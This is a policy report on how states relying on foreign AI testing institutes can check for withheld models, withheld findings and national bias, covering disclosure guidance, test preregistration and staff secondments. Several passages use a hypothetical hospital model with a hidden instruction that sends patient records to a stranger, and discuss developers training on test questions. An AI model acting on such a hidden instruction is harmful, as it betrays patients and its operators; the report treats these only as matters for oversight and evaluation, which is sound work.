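The evidence that Anthropic had resumed sending new models is weaker. The institute published its study of the July incident on 23 October, after the reversal, but the study examined Mythos 5, which the institute had had since the summer.

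### What other institutes had

If only American organisations had Mythos 5.1 at launch, as Anthropic's announcement indicates, then other members of the Network, including the EU, Japan, Singapore and Canada, also lacked it. That inference rests on one sentence from the company, and it doesn't establish whether or when those institutes received earlier Mythos models. Jones quotes Canada's finance minister, François-Philippe Champagne, calling the original Mythos serious enough for the attention of every finance minister. His concern doesn't show that Canada's institute had access to the model, and Jones does not say whether it did.

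In Politico's account, the September request named only the UK institute. The reasons behind it would apply equally to institutes in Japan or Canada, because the companies would still be American. But the reported reversal concerned Britain, so an institute in another country could not safely assume that the reversal applied to it.

American evaluators gained access during the same months. In May the US government announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and a spokesperson said that its earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI had been updated (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). In October Anthropic gave researchers from METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, the same access to its internal systems that its employees have. Abdullahi's *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*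 (2026) notes that the arrangement raised questions about independent oversight.

METR could be a useful extra source for a relying state. It does not answer to the US government, and a rule against sharing with foreigners does not apply to it. But it works under American law, and developers give it access voluntarily, as they do the UK institute, so it is at best a partial substitute.

### How the hedges would have fared

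If the health ministry from the earlier examples had decided in August 2026 to rely on both the US centre and the UK institute, it would have had no British evaluation of Mythos 5.1. Adding the Japanese or Singaporean institute would not have helped if it depended on the same American permission. For the same reason, a fourth institute added so little in the earlier calculation when a single gatekeeper controlled access.

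Reading reports from several institutes would still have helped the ministry, provided that it treated a missing report as a reason to wait. Under a rule such as "no purchase until two institutes have published", withholding a model from testers delays the purchase, which is much better than false reassurance. The rule would not have helped against attackers, who can use a hacking model on a hospital's network whether or not the hospital buys it. A warning that comes 40 days late may be of very little use against such attacks.

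Joint testing would have run into the same obstacle, because two institutes can't jointly test a model that only one of them has. The US centre and the UK institute had already run several joint tests, but that working relationship didn't protect the British side because the request came from a White House office that had taken no part in them. A written agreement between governments might have protected it better, even if only by making the request more embarrassing.

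An official seconded to London in September would have had no more access to Mythos 5.1 than the British staff did. A secondment to the US centre might not help either. Stan reports that the earlier US restriction blocked release to "any foreign national", and a rule with that wording would presumably apply to a foreign official working in Washington.

Published methodology helps least with withheld models. An institute can explain every prompt and token limit in its tests of GPT-6 Astra without revealing anything about Mythos 5.1. A public list of tested models would be more useful, especially if it showed when the institute received each model, when the model was released, and whether the safeguards were on. Such a list would have settled the doubt about GPT-6.2 Astra, and readers would have noticed a leading model's absence within days.

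Open-weight models were never at risk of being withheld in this way. The review process that the administration agreed with technology companies in August covers only closed models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). The gap in access therefore affected American closed models, for which Britain most needed the developers' cooperation.

A legal right of access is the obvious alternative to relying on companies' goodwill. In a speech on AI risks on 12 October, published by the government as *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), Narayan made a general promise to "legislate wherever necessary". But even a law requiring companies to submit models before selling them in Britain would not have covered Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was not offering it to British customers.

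### Why the White House may have changed course

The episode's importance is easy to overstate. The press reported the Mythos 5.1 story within eight days of the launch and the request itself within about three weeks, and the US government then backed down in 17 days. If attempts to cut off an ally usually go this way, relying states need not worry much about them.

The UK institute's standing may have contributed to the reversal. Bloomberg calls it the best-funded government body of its kind, and its tests have found dozens of weaknesses in frontier models that developers would want to fix. American companies therefore lose useful findings when it is cut off. But this is an inference, since neither government has given the institute's quality as the reason for the reversal. Its standing was also just as high in September, and it didn't prevent the request.

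The change may have other explanations. The Telegraph said that Narayan had lobbied for it, and Narayan credited a recent AI summit hosted by King Charles with bringing ministers and technology executives together. Reuters saw a generally softer American stance and noted that Trump's AI task force had told developers two days earlier to report security incidents. US agencies may also have finished the reviews they wanted to do first.

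Most of these explanations would not reassure a smaller state. A country without a well-known institute, a cabinet minister for AI or a king who can summon the heads of AI companies might have waited much longer, and foreign newspapers might not have noticed. A single case doesn't show how much longer, or how often governments make such requests, but it does show that a close ally with the largest government testing team in the world can lose early access to a frontier model without any change in the law.

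The case also provides no evidence for or against home-state bias. Nobody has shown that American reviewers were lenient with Mythos 5.1, but withholding the model from British testers removed the second evaluation that might have revealed any leniency.

### Findings leave less trace than models

The withholding of Mythos 5.1 was hard to hide because Anthropic had announced who could use the model, the UK institute had tested its predecessor, and officials in two countries knew that something had changed. A withheld finding is harder to notice because no public launch draws attention to it. If the institute had received Mythos 5.1, found a serious weakness and agreed to keep quiet, the public would have seen a seemingly ordinary evaluation that left out the weakness.

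This affects what a relying state should conclude from the public record. Suppose, for illustration, that each withheld model has an 80% chance of becoming public within two months and each withheld finding a 10% chance, all independently. If governments withheld five models, the chance that none became public in that time would be 0.2^5, or about 3 in 10,000. If institutes withheld five findings, it would be 0.9^5, or about 59%, so the lack of any known case would be weak evidence that no findings had been withheld.

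The autumn may have made this problem slightly worse, because it reminded the UK institute that it works by permission and so has a reason not to annoy the developers or their government. Nothing the institute has published since shows any sign of such caution. Its December report on Zero Energy was almost certainly unwelcome at OpenAI, and it has written frankly about the failure of its own test site in July. But if the institute were censoring itself by not publishing some reports, a ministry would have no way to count them.

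The ministry can at least ask an institute to state, for each model, whether it has left any serious finding out of its public report. The institute may be willing to answer even if it will not describe the weakness. A false "no" would be a scandal if it came out, and a refusal to answer would give the ministry reason to be careful.

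## What published methodology lets an outsider check

Even if an institute assures the ministry that it has left out no serious finding, the ministry still has to judge the findings that the institute published. It can't do that from a score alone. A relying state can ask for eight items with every evaluation:

| Item | Questions for the institute | Bias that the answers could expose |
|---|---|---|
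| Purpose | Which decision, users and harms did you have in mind? | Choosing risks that matter mainly to the home state |
| Model version and settings | Which version did you test, on whose servers, with which safeguards and token allowance? | Comparing a home model at its best with a foreign one at its worst |
| Datasets | Where did the tasks come from, in which languages, and could a developer have seen them? | Choosing tasks that home models do well on |
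| Elicitation | Which prompts and tools did you try on each model, and for how long? | Working harder on one country's models |
| Scoring | Who or what graded the answers, by which rules, and how often did human graders disagree? | Grading one country's models leniently |
| Uncertainty | How much would the score vary with other questions or another run? | Presenting a chance difference as a national lead |
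| Limitations | Which tests failed, and which results did you leave out? | Reporting selectively |
| Money and influence | Who paid, who read the draft, and what did they change? | Giving way to a developer or the home government |

The ministry should ask for the scoring figures for each model separately. Suppose an automated judge passes 90% of a home model's answers and 90% of a foreign model's, while human graders would pass 82% and 88%. The judge overrates the home model by 8 points and the foreign one by 2, giving the home model an undeserved 6-point advantage. If the institute reported only the judge's average error of 5 points, the figure would be correct but would hide this bias.

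### Current guidance

In February 2026, the Network's members agreed that evaluations should be transparent and, in principle, repeatable. According to AISI, they did not settle what evaluators should share or withhold.

In July, the Canadian government's innovation department, ISED, published the Canadian institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* The paper recommends that evaluators state the purpose of a test and the use it is meant to inform, document the method, specify the exact model and its configuration, report uncertainty and limitations, and practise selective disclosure.

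Selective disclosure covers datasets with dangerous content, lessons from attacking a model, and test questions that developers might train on. An evaluator that withholds a dangerous dataset should still explain how it built and validated the set, and could add invented sample questions. The public gets enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as governments can get more under suitable controls, and developers may get full details of a weakness so that they can fix it. Members of the Network could receive jailbreak results as trusted bodies, under the same controls. A ministry in one of the many countries outside the Network would first have to persuade an institute to trust it.

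ISED also lists conflicts of interest among the minimum disclosures, though not among its five headline recommendations. This disclosure covers the evaluator's relationship with the model's developer or deployer. An institute could truthfully report no such ties while its government tries to boost that developer's exports. A state relying on the institute's results should therefore also ask about that government's interests.

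ISED wants almost every evaluation to include a confidence interval, the range in which the score would probably fall if the evaluator used other, similar questions. A model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% interval of 74% to 89%, so 100 questions are far too few to reveal a 3-point bias. If an institute tested two models on separate sets of questions, it would need more than 1,000 questions in each set to distinguish a 3-point gap around that score from chance.

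*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the first best-practice document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, was completed the same month and is more technical. It covers tests that a program or another model grades, mainly existing capability tests. It recommends scoring every model by the same rules but allows different prompts when evaluators want to find the best each model can do. This makes sense because a prompt that suits one model may hold another back, but it also lets a biased institute work harder on its home models.

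The Network recommends that evaluators record every change they make, the reason for it and its effect on the results. They should also tune their prompts on one part of the questions, typically 70–80%, and report scores only from the rest. Otherwise, an institute could inflate a home model's score by tuning on the same questions it reports. Evaluators should keep full logs, including the model version, the provider and the exact version of the code. The guide does not tell them to publish these records, so a relying state would have to ask for them.

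The guide does not cover agent tests, red-teaming or the interpretation of results. Agent tests and red-teaming produce many of the findings on hacking and jailbreaks that governments worry about most. AISI reports that the members will focus particularly on agents next.

The guide's omission of interpretation matters more for bias, because an institute could follow every step and still describe the same score more favourably for a model from its own country. One safeguard would be to decide what each score means before testing. The French institute comes close to this in its own July paper, which AISI summarises, by advising evaluators with limited resources to settle first what decision the work will inform and which results would change the next step.

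The Network built its guide on NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmark tests that NIST published in 2026. The members took three principles for designing a test from the draft: comparability, conditions that resemble real use, and control of costs. Their guide also refers readers to the draft for more detail on agents. Shared guidance makes results from different countries easier to compare, but it could also spread one body's blind spots to every country that uses it.

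Stosz and colleagues wrote AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluators, in 2025. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a set of minimum operating conditions, including enough technical access to assess whatever the evaluator is testing. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks and helped develop AEF-1, says it applies the standard by disclosing its funding, accepting no payment that depends on the results, and keeping control of the analysis. Developers can read a report before publication and point out confidential business information, but they have no authority to remove unfavourable findings. If SecureBio redacts anything, it states whether the redaction materially affects the conclusions.

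These rules protect evaluators mainly from developers. A government institute could follow them and still let its own ministry soften a report. But it could easily apply the redaction rule to cuts its government requests. Readers would then know that something important was missing, even if they could not tell what.

### What evaluators disclose in practice

Evaluators used to disclose much less than this guidance recommends. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 reports that developers and outside testers published on leading AI models between 2023 and early 2025. It scored each report on nine components, giving 0 for no coverage, 1 for minimal coverage and 2 for comprehensive coverage.

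The reports scored fairly well on what the evaluators tested (an average of 1.25) and how they tested it (1.15). They scored badly on the evaluators' access and resources (0.35), and worst on what Staufer and colleagues call integrity (0.15), which covers how an organisation chose its evaluators, who paid them and what conflicts of interest they had. Only 3 of the 20 reports gave any details on integrity, mostly about people hired for comparison with the model, not the main testing team. None stated what would make its findings out of date.

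Three of the reports came from government institutes: an early set of UK evaluations and the joint British and American reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. The two joint reports ranked among the top five of the 20 by average score, but all three government reports scored zero on integrity. The institutes were better at explaining their tests than at explaining who had influence over them, and a state worried about home-state bias needs to know both. The sample is small, the scale is coarse, and the scores measure how fully evaluators reported their work, not how well they did it. The reports predate the July guidance, so institutes may have improved since.

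If a report doesn't describe the testers' access, readers can miss a serious weakness in the evaluation. Charnock and colleagues note that the UK institute and Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. They read the European Union's code of practice for AI developers as treating at least 20 business days as appropriate for most major risks. A reader who doesn't know how long the testers had might take "no serious risk found" as much stronger evidence than it is.

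*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a newer and much larger count, also found big gaps. It collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models from leaderboards, papers, company blogs and similar sources, and checked whether each came with the basic settings needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature, token limit and prompt. At least one setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported results, the outside parties supplied the settings 16.6% of the time and the developers never did.

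Reuel and colleagues also found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases. Without the evaluation settings, a reader can't tell whether such a gap comes from bias, a different prompt or a bug. These figures cover public reporting in general and don't show how institutes compare with everyone else.

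Nobody outside the institutes appears to have rerun an institute's own test and published the result. The nearest case is the 2024 pilot, where the teams shared code and logs and traced Singapore's low maths score to its settings. A written summary of the method would probably not have been enough. An outsider would also need the model and the computing power, so Adan and colleagues treat the ability to replicate and continue an evaluation as part of independence. They found no public record of how long Kenya's access lasted in the 2025 agent exercise or whether it could be renewed.

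### What Britain and the United States might share

A relying state could also ask for material that institutes do not publish. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes that the two institutes share information with the rest of the Network by default if it includes no company secrets and a leak could neither help someone build more capable systems nor threaten national security. Otherwise, they would hold it back for now, though they might still share it with a trusted ally. They would decide unclear cases one by one.

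| Share by default | Decide case by case | Withhold from the Network |
|---|---|---|
| Lessons on running an institute | Detailed test methods | Unreleased models |
| Standards for evaluation and risk management | Test results, once the model is out | Test results before release |
| Testing software | Early safety research | Proprietary information such as model weights |
| Definitions of AI incidents | Risk estimates and forecasts | Reports of cyber incidents at AI companies |

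Thurnherr's reasons mostly concern what Britain and the United States could lose. Companies might stop giving the institutes access if their secrets leaked. A leak could also help a rival state catch up or help a criminal misuse a model. But sharing also builds trust, spreads the work and makes developers less likely to move to wherever the rules are weakest.

Under this plan, a relying state would receive the testing software freely but might not receive the detailed methods or results it would need to look for bias. It would also get no results before a model's release, so delays in sharing would be normal and would not look like strategic withholding. Thurnherr expects the balance to change if the institutes gain legal powers to demand information, since they would depend less on the companies' goodwill.

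The paper also argues for keeping some work separate. If institutes share so much that nobody repeats anyone else's research, they may all rely on the same mistaken method. A relying state would therefore do better with shared logs and independent tests than with a single test that every institute has adopted.

### The case for secrecy

Institutes have strong reasons to keep some of their methods secret. A full account of how testers broke a model's safeguards would also show attackers how to do the same. Thurnherr points out that even bare results can lead a hostile group to research it hadn't considered. Nobody can take back a publication, and while a developer can fix a model on its own servers, it can't recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

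Secrecy also keeps tests accurate, because developers may train on published questions. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, add that a developer can build a model to suit a test even if it knows only the scoring method. Running a test can also reveal its questions, because a developer that hosts the model may be able to record them. This concern helps explain why OpenAI's o3 was tested on a "semi-private" set of ARC-AGI puzzles and not on the fully private set.

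Exposing test questions to developers could itself produce a national bias. Suppose an institute tests home models through their developers' services but runs foreign open-weight models on its own servers. Only the home developers could then see the questions and train on them. Publishing every question would remove this advantage, but every developer could then train on them, making the next evaluation less reliable. On the most dangerous subjects, publication could also help attackers, and both effects would harm relying states too.

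Somebody outside the institute can check secret material without making it public. Cleared foreign officials or a third party could read the logs, rerun part of the test and publish a short statement on whether the evidence supports the conclusions. The check needn't be large. If an institute has wrongly scored 10% of its transcripts, a reviewer who reads 30 chosen at random has a 96% chance (1 − 0.9^30) of seeing at least one mistake. The reviewer must draw the sample from a complete list of runs, because otherwise the institute could leave out the awkward ones.

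Charnock and colleagues list measures that other industries already use to let outsiders examine sensitive material: non-disclosure agreements, staff screening, temporary accounts and document rooms on the owner's premises. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes written terms for reviewers who work inside an AI company, including access rights, rules on conflicts of interest and possibly rotation, so that reviewers don't grow too close to the people they review. It also warns that giving the company too much control over reviewers' notes could undermine their independence.

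Some outside checks on AI developers are starting to appear. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot between Google DeepMind and AVERI, an auditing organisation, in which Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts. It also reports that an Illinois law will require the largest AI developers to commission independent audits and publish summaries from 2028.

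These arrangements let outsiders review a company, but a relying state needs someone to review a foreign government's institute. The institute would have to open its own records, and its government could refuse to clear the reviewer. The technology for protecting both developers' and testers' secrets at once is also immature, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls the task "broadly unexplored".

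The ministry would also have to trust the reviewer, since it couldn't see the evidence itself. Several relying states could jointly choose and pay a reviewer who was independent of the institute. For jailbreak methods and dangerous biology, this kind of confidential review would probably serve those states better than publication. It is a poor reason to withhold token limits, scoring rules or the names of the draft's readers, because publishing these would rarely help an attacker.

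### Registering tests in advance

Publication and confidential review are best at detecting bias in how an institute ran a test. Bias in the choice of tests is harder to see because the report doesn't show which other tests the institute considered, and neither method can reveal a finding the institute never reported. Advance registration might help with both problems, because the institute would file its plan with an outside body before testing and readers could later compare the plan with the report. The participants in the 2024 pilot discussed registering plans this way.

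A good plan would name the model, the tests, the comparison models, the scoring rules and the score that would count as a serious risk. Prompts are harder to fix in advance because testers have to experiment, but the institute could register how many hours and tokens it will spend on each model. If the plan is sensitive, the institute could publish only a digital fingerprint of the file (a short code that changes if anyone alters the text) and release the plan later.

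Registering tests in advance would stop an institute from choosing them after seeing the results. Suppose a home model and a foreign model are equally good, and the gap between them on any one benchmark varies by chance, with a standard deviation of 4 points. If an institute ran ten benchmarks and published the three most favourable to the home model, that model would appear to lead by about 4 points on average, even though every published score was correct. If the institute had to name the three benchmarks before running them, the average lead would be zero.

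That protection fails if the institute already knows which benchmarks favour home models. If earlier tests showed home models leading by 4 points on three of the ten benchmarks and level on the other seven, the institute could register those three and honestly report a 4-point lead. If an outsider drew three of the ten at random, the expected lead would fall to 1.2 points. Relying states could also propose some of the tests, which would help with subjects the institute has no interest in, such as drug doses in a small language.

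The institute might also test first and register afterwards. The developer's record of when access began would reveal this for an unreleased model, but outsiders could not detect it for an open-weight model.

The glossary of the Network's guide describes preregistration as best practice and defines it as documenting, reviewing and approving the experiments and a draft report before work on the model starts. But none of the steps in the main text includes preregistration, and the definition doesn't require anyone outside the institute to see the plan. An institute could therefore keep the plan private, rewrite it later, and still meet the definition.

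A public register of tests would do more to discourage institutes from withholding results because, like a public list of tested models, it would let outsiders see when a result was missing. If an institute had registered a test of the hospital model and published no result after six months, the ministry could ask what had happened. The institute would have to give a reason, which might be an innocent one, such as a failed test or a shortage of staff.

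A register helps least with unplanned discoveries. Red-teamers look for weaknesses by trying whatever seems promising, so they can't list their findings in advance. If one of them found the hidden instruction that makes the hospital model send patient records to a stranger, the institute could keep the discovery secret and still publish every result it had registered.

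## What seconded staff can see and whom they serve

The main attraction of secondment for a relying state is that its own employee sees the work before anyone decides what to publish. An official who was working beside the red-teamers when they made an unplanned discovery would know about it, even though a register of tests can't show it.

### How a secondment works

The European Commission, the executive body of the European Union, has borrowed officials from national governments for decades. In *Bridge-Builders or Bridgeheads in Brussels?*, Suvarierol and van den Berg describe the terms for these "seconded national experts". Experts stay for six months to four years. Their home employers keep paying their salaries, which cost Dutch organisations about €3 million a year, and the Commission adds an allowance for living abroad. Experts must take instructions only from the Commission and act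 only in its interest, and they cannot make commitments on its behalf. They are supposed to return to their old employers afterwards.

If the health ministry sent an official to a foreign institute on similar terms, it would hope the official could see how long the testers spent tuning prompts for each model, which tests they dropped and what a senior reviewer cut from the draft. It would also hope the official came home able to run evaluations, or at least to ask better questions about those run by others.

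Confidentiality limits a seconded official's ability to watch the host's work much more than their ability to learn from it. According to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the British and American institutes share information only as national laws and their contracts allow. A developer that grants early access could presumably insist on a contract that keeps foreign officials away from the model. The host government might also refuse the official security clearance, and a legal ban on access by foreign nationals, like the American one of June 2026, would rule out access altogether. The official could then study only open-weight models and public benchmarks, which the ministry could have done without a secondment.

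Even an official with full clearance sees only part of the work. Suppose the institute runs 40 evaluations in a year and leaves a serious finding out of two of the reports. An official who works on 10 evaluations picked at random has about a 44% chance of working on at least one of those two (1 − 30/40 × 29/39). If the institute chooses the assignments instead, it can reduce that chance to zero.

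A promise of secrecy may also prevent the official from passing on what they see. If they learned that the hospital model can send patient records to a stranger, they could not tell the ministry. A narrow exception could let the official confirm or contradict the institute's statement about whether it had left a serious finding out of a report, without describing the finding.

### What governments have agreed

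Governments have promised staff exchanges between institutes at least three times:

| Date | Governments | Wording on staff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 April 2024 | UK and US | "explore personnel exchanges" |
| 20 May 2024 | UK and Canada | "a new secondments initiative" |
| 13 October 2026 | UK and Canada | "exploring staff exchanges" |

The official summary of the first agreement commits the UK and US institutes only to exploring staff exchanges. The announcements made the commitment sound firmer. The US Department of Commerce put "expert personnel exchanges" in the heading of its press release, and the UK institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, promised in *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* to "enable expert talent transfers".

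Britain and Canada began with a stronger promise. The UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership* (2024) lists the secondments initiative first among the areas of cooperation. In Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK on advancing artificial intelligence*, the ministers undertook to "put measures in place" for secondments before they had negotiated a formal memorandum or Canada had opened its institute. Nearly two and a half years later, the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) described the two governments as "exploring" exchanges. That word suggests exchanges were not already under way, so the 2024 initiative probably led to few secondments or none.

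There is no known record of an official from one institute on secondment at another, and none of the three governments appears to have published a count of secondments. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), which briefs the minister for questions in Parliament, covers the Canadian institute's joint work in some detail. It mentions a $1 million partnership with the UK institute on alignment research (how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and a research agenda, written with Australia, on AI-generated content, but no exchange of staff. A short briefing could easily leave out one or two people, and other members of the Network may have unannounced arrangements.

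The nearest documented scheme, Mitacs' *UK–Canada Partnership Creates Artificial Intelligence Safety Exchange Program*, was for academics. It offered 35 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers a stay of 12 to 24 weeks in the other country, with a stipend of 6,000 Canadian dollars. It is unclear how many went. Visiting academics have no particular reason to see an institute's unpublished files.

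The October 2026 partnership also provides for "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". The Five Eyes is an intelligence-sharing alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. Six of the Network's ten founders, including Japan, Kenya and Singapore, have no access to those channels. The health ministry also lacks access if its country is outside the alliance. Canada might therefore receive a warning about the hospital model within days, while Kenya might never receive it.

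The security reason for this is good, since the people at each end already hold clearances that the other governments recognise. But the findings a relying state most needs would be shared through a channel that most states can't use. A secondee from outside the alliance would probably be excluded from it too, even while working in the same building as the people who write the reports.

Such a state does have native speakers to offer. The Network's joint exercises showed how badly automated judges handle Kiswahili and Telugu, so an institute that wants to test in those languages needs people who speak them. An official seconded to grade responses has to read the transcripts, and so is well placed to notice lenient scoring. Singapore's institute, which led the multilingual work, might be a more willing host than London or Washington. Several small states could also share the cost of one official,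 although they would have to agree on whom to send.

### Whose side national experts take in Brussels

No secondments between AI institutes have been documented, so the best evidence on secondees' loyalties comes from the Commission. *The Compound Machinery of Government*, by Trondal, van den Berg and Suvarierol, combines three surveys with 50 interviews. One survey, from 2004, reached 72 experts from the Nordic countries, mostly Swedes and Norwegians. The other two covered Dutch experts, 46 who were still in Brussels and a group who had left. The article reports 51 replies from those who had left, but Suvarierol and van den Berg explain that 51 were contacted and 44 replied. This fits the 86% response rate that both studies give, so the total is probably 162 replies, not the published 169.

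The researchers asked whether seconded experts act as independent experts or as representatives of their states. Between 74% and 94% of each group chose the independent end of the scale, and no more than 7% chose the other end. They also asked the experts how loyal they felt to various bodies, and let them give a high rating to as many as they liked:

| Share feeling very or fairly strong loyalty to | Nordic, in Brussels | Dutch, in Brussels | Dutch, after leaving |
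|---|---|---|---|
| The unit where they now work | 84% | 98% | 90% |
| The Commission as a whole | 69% | 70% | 42% |
| Their home ministry | Not given | 73% | 77% |
| Their home state or its administration | 9% | 33% | 72% |
| Their national government | 5% | 13% | 45% |

Trondal and colleagues conclude that the experts' main loyalty is not to their paymaster. That holds for national governments as a whole, but the Dutch experts in Brussels felt about as loyal to their home ministries as to the Commission. Most seem to have been loyal to both. The last two columns describe different groups of people, so they don't prove that anyone's loyalties changed when they returned home, though that is the natural reading.

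A larger survey had similar results. In early 2011, Trondal, Murdoch and Geys (2015), in *National officials working for the Commission display a surprising amount of independence*, surveyed all 1,098 experts then at the Commission, and about 400 replied. They asked how far the experts felt they represented the Commission or their own government in daily work, and how much weight they gave to each one's interests when making a proposal. The Commission scored higher on both. Experts who felt they were treated the same as permanent staff leaned further towards the Commission, while expecting to return to a job at home made surprisingly little difference.

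The experts reported all of this about themselves. An official who had been passing secrets home would be unlikely to admit it in a survey, and people who apply to work in Brussels may have liked the Commission before they arrived.

The Dutch interviews suggest that information did flow home. Just over half of the experts then in Brussels used their Dutch contacts every week, and just over half sent written information home every month. Some described their role as that of an "antenna" or an "infiltrator". One said that early notice lets officials at home prepare amendments, alliances or even "sabotage strategies" before the Commission has finished a proposal. The host can exploit a secondee too. Another expert recalled being used by a head of unit at the Commission to leak information to the Dutch side.

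Practice varied by country. Dutch experts thought that Britain and France gave their secondees much more direction, though this is secondhand. One Dutch department, by contrast, told its staff to avoid their seconded colleague when they visited Brussels, in case they learned something confidential.

A secondee can bring in a national view without being told to. Several Dutch experts said they influenced proposals simply by "thinking as a Dutchman". In an AI institute this could be useful, because an official from the health ministry might ask why nobody had tested drug doses in a small language. It could also be harmful, because an official from a country with its own AI company might find reasons to go easy on that company's model and sincerely believe them.

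The comparison with AI institutes fails because loyalty to the host means something different there. The Commission is supposed to serve all its member states, so an expert who adopts its outlook usually takes a wider view. The UK institute serves Britain, so a foreign official who adopts its outlook takes on a British view of which risks matter and may stop noticing the bias that the ministry wanted someone to look for.

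The 2011 survey suggests a further difficulty. A host that treats secondees like permanent staff will probably show them more, but it may also win them over, which could make them less inclined to complain about what they see.

### The weapons inspectors in Iraq

A secondee who remains too loyal to the home state can do more damage. In 1991 the UN Security Council set up a special commission, UNSCOM, to verify that Iraq gave up its chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles. The United Nations (2000) noted that UNSCOM had relied mainly on staff lent and paid by national governments.

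In January 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used UNSCOM's work to gather intelligence on Saddam Hussein's security services. The Clinton administration confirmed part of the story, saying it had installed equipment in Iraq to intercept coded radio messages at UNSCOM's request, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*. The Washington Post reported that the Americans gave UNSCOM's leaders the portion relevant to disarmament and kept other material. UNSCOM got help it wanted, but it depended on the United States to decide what was relevant.

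A second story in the Post that March was more serious, though it rested on unnamed officials. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* summarises it. UNSCOM had cameras at Iraqi sites, and American technicians installed the system that sent the pictures to Baghdad. The technicians allegedly hid antennas in it to intercept messages between Iraqi commanders, for purposes unrelated to UNSCOM's mandate and without its knowledge. CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* adds that, according to the Post, these technicians were intelligence operatives and at least two others the US government had lent to run the cameras worked for the CIA.

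A White House spokesman said that everything the United States did was to support UNSCOM, but would not say whether it had withheld information from UNSCOM. Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, and both of UNSCOM's chairmen denied knowing of such an operation. The Independent later reported, also citing unnamed sources, that British MI6 officers had served on the inspection teams too.

These reports changed how the UN recruited inspectors, but they can't have caused Iraq's ban on inspections, which began in August 1998, before they appeared. In March 1999 a United Nations panel advised the UN to limit its use of lent staff, employ more people directly, and accept intelligence from governments without giving any back. Fourteen of the panel's 20 members came from UNSCOM and the International Atomic Energy Agency, so much of this advice came from people who had worked under the old system.

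That December the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC. Its chairman, Hans Blix, planned for the UN to employ most of the staff under a rule that forbids them to seek or take instructions from any government. Experts lent free of charge by governments would need his express approval. Rice (2000), in *UN Security Council Approves UNMOVIC Plan*, links the one-way rule on intelligence to the spying allegations and reports that the Council approved the plan quickly.

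The new rules left staff with few ties to their home governments. In Hansard (2002), the record of the British Parliament, a Foreign Office minister says that seven Britons worked full-time for UNMOVIC "as far as we are aware", and that UNMOVIC did not have to tell the British government whom it hired.

This protects an inspectorate from the states that supply its staff, but it also prevents a relying state from hearing privately from its own nationals, which is what that state wants from a secondment. A government that doubted UNMOVIC's findings could not ask its nationals there for a private account and had to trust the organisation. The approach also needs an international body with its own employees, whereas the Network is a forum that relies on its members' testers.

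### When a secondee can act as a check

UNSCOM's history gives a host institute good reason to be wary of foreign staff. An unpublished weakness in a widely used model could be as useful to an intelligence agency as Iraqi radio traffic was. AI developers also mostly grant access voluntarily, whereas Iraq was legally obliged to admit inspectors, so the host might lose access to the next model after a single leak through a secondee. It could therefore reasonably be stricter with foreign staff than the UN was.

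Another advantage of AI testing over Brussels or Baghdad is that testers' work leaves logs, which make bias easier to check. It is hard to prove that a Dutch outlook shaped a sentence in a draft law, but if a colleague suspects that a secondee has graded a home company's model too kindly, they can grade the same transcripts again. The secondee can also use the logs to check the host's work.

The sending state's interests matter most, because an official from a close ally would probably share the host's blind spots. Unfortunately, most states with no AI industry to protect are outside the intelligence alliances, and hosts will be slowest to grant security clearance to officials from those states.

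The terms of a secondment should be settled before the official arrives, because asking for more access partway through can look like spying. The official should see a complete list of the host institute's evaluations and choose some of them to work on. They should also be able to attach a signed objection to a report they helped write. The host could check the objection for dangerous details, but not remove it.

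The ministry also has to stay in touch with the official it seconds. About half of the former Dutch experts said that their employers had shown too little interest in what they could offer, and many used the phrase "out of sight, out of mind". An official who hears from the ministry every week is less likely to drift towards the host's view, if someone there understands the work well enough to ask about token limits. Replacing the official every year or two might also limit this drift, although each newcomer would need months to become useful.

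Seconded staff don't always bring their skills home. When Suvarierol and van den Berg surveyed 43 Dutch experts formerly seconded to the Commission, only 27 (63%) were working for their old organisation. Many felt the secondment had done nothing for their careers, since they stayed at the same rank while colleagues at home were promoted. Of the former experts, 17.5% never used their Commission contacts in their new jobs, and another 25% used them only once a year.

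A ministry that sends its only AI specialist abroad therefore risks losing them, quite possibly to an AI company that pays several times as much. It should offer the specialist a better job on return, one that involves testing models. If the specialist does come back, the ministry gains someone who can rerun a foreign institute's tests on an open-weight model, even if the host never showed them anything secret.

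## How other fields handle untrusted national laboratories

A small state can't place an official in every foreign laboratory it relies on. Other fields faced this problem long before AI and mostly dealt with it by comparing results. Chemical weapons inspectors send one sample to several laboratories, and national measurement institutes take turns measuring the same object. Singapore's medicines regulator shortens its review of drugs that two foreign agencies have approved. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites.

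### Splitting a chemical sample

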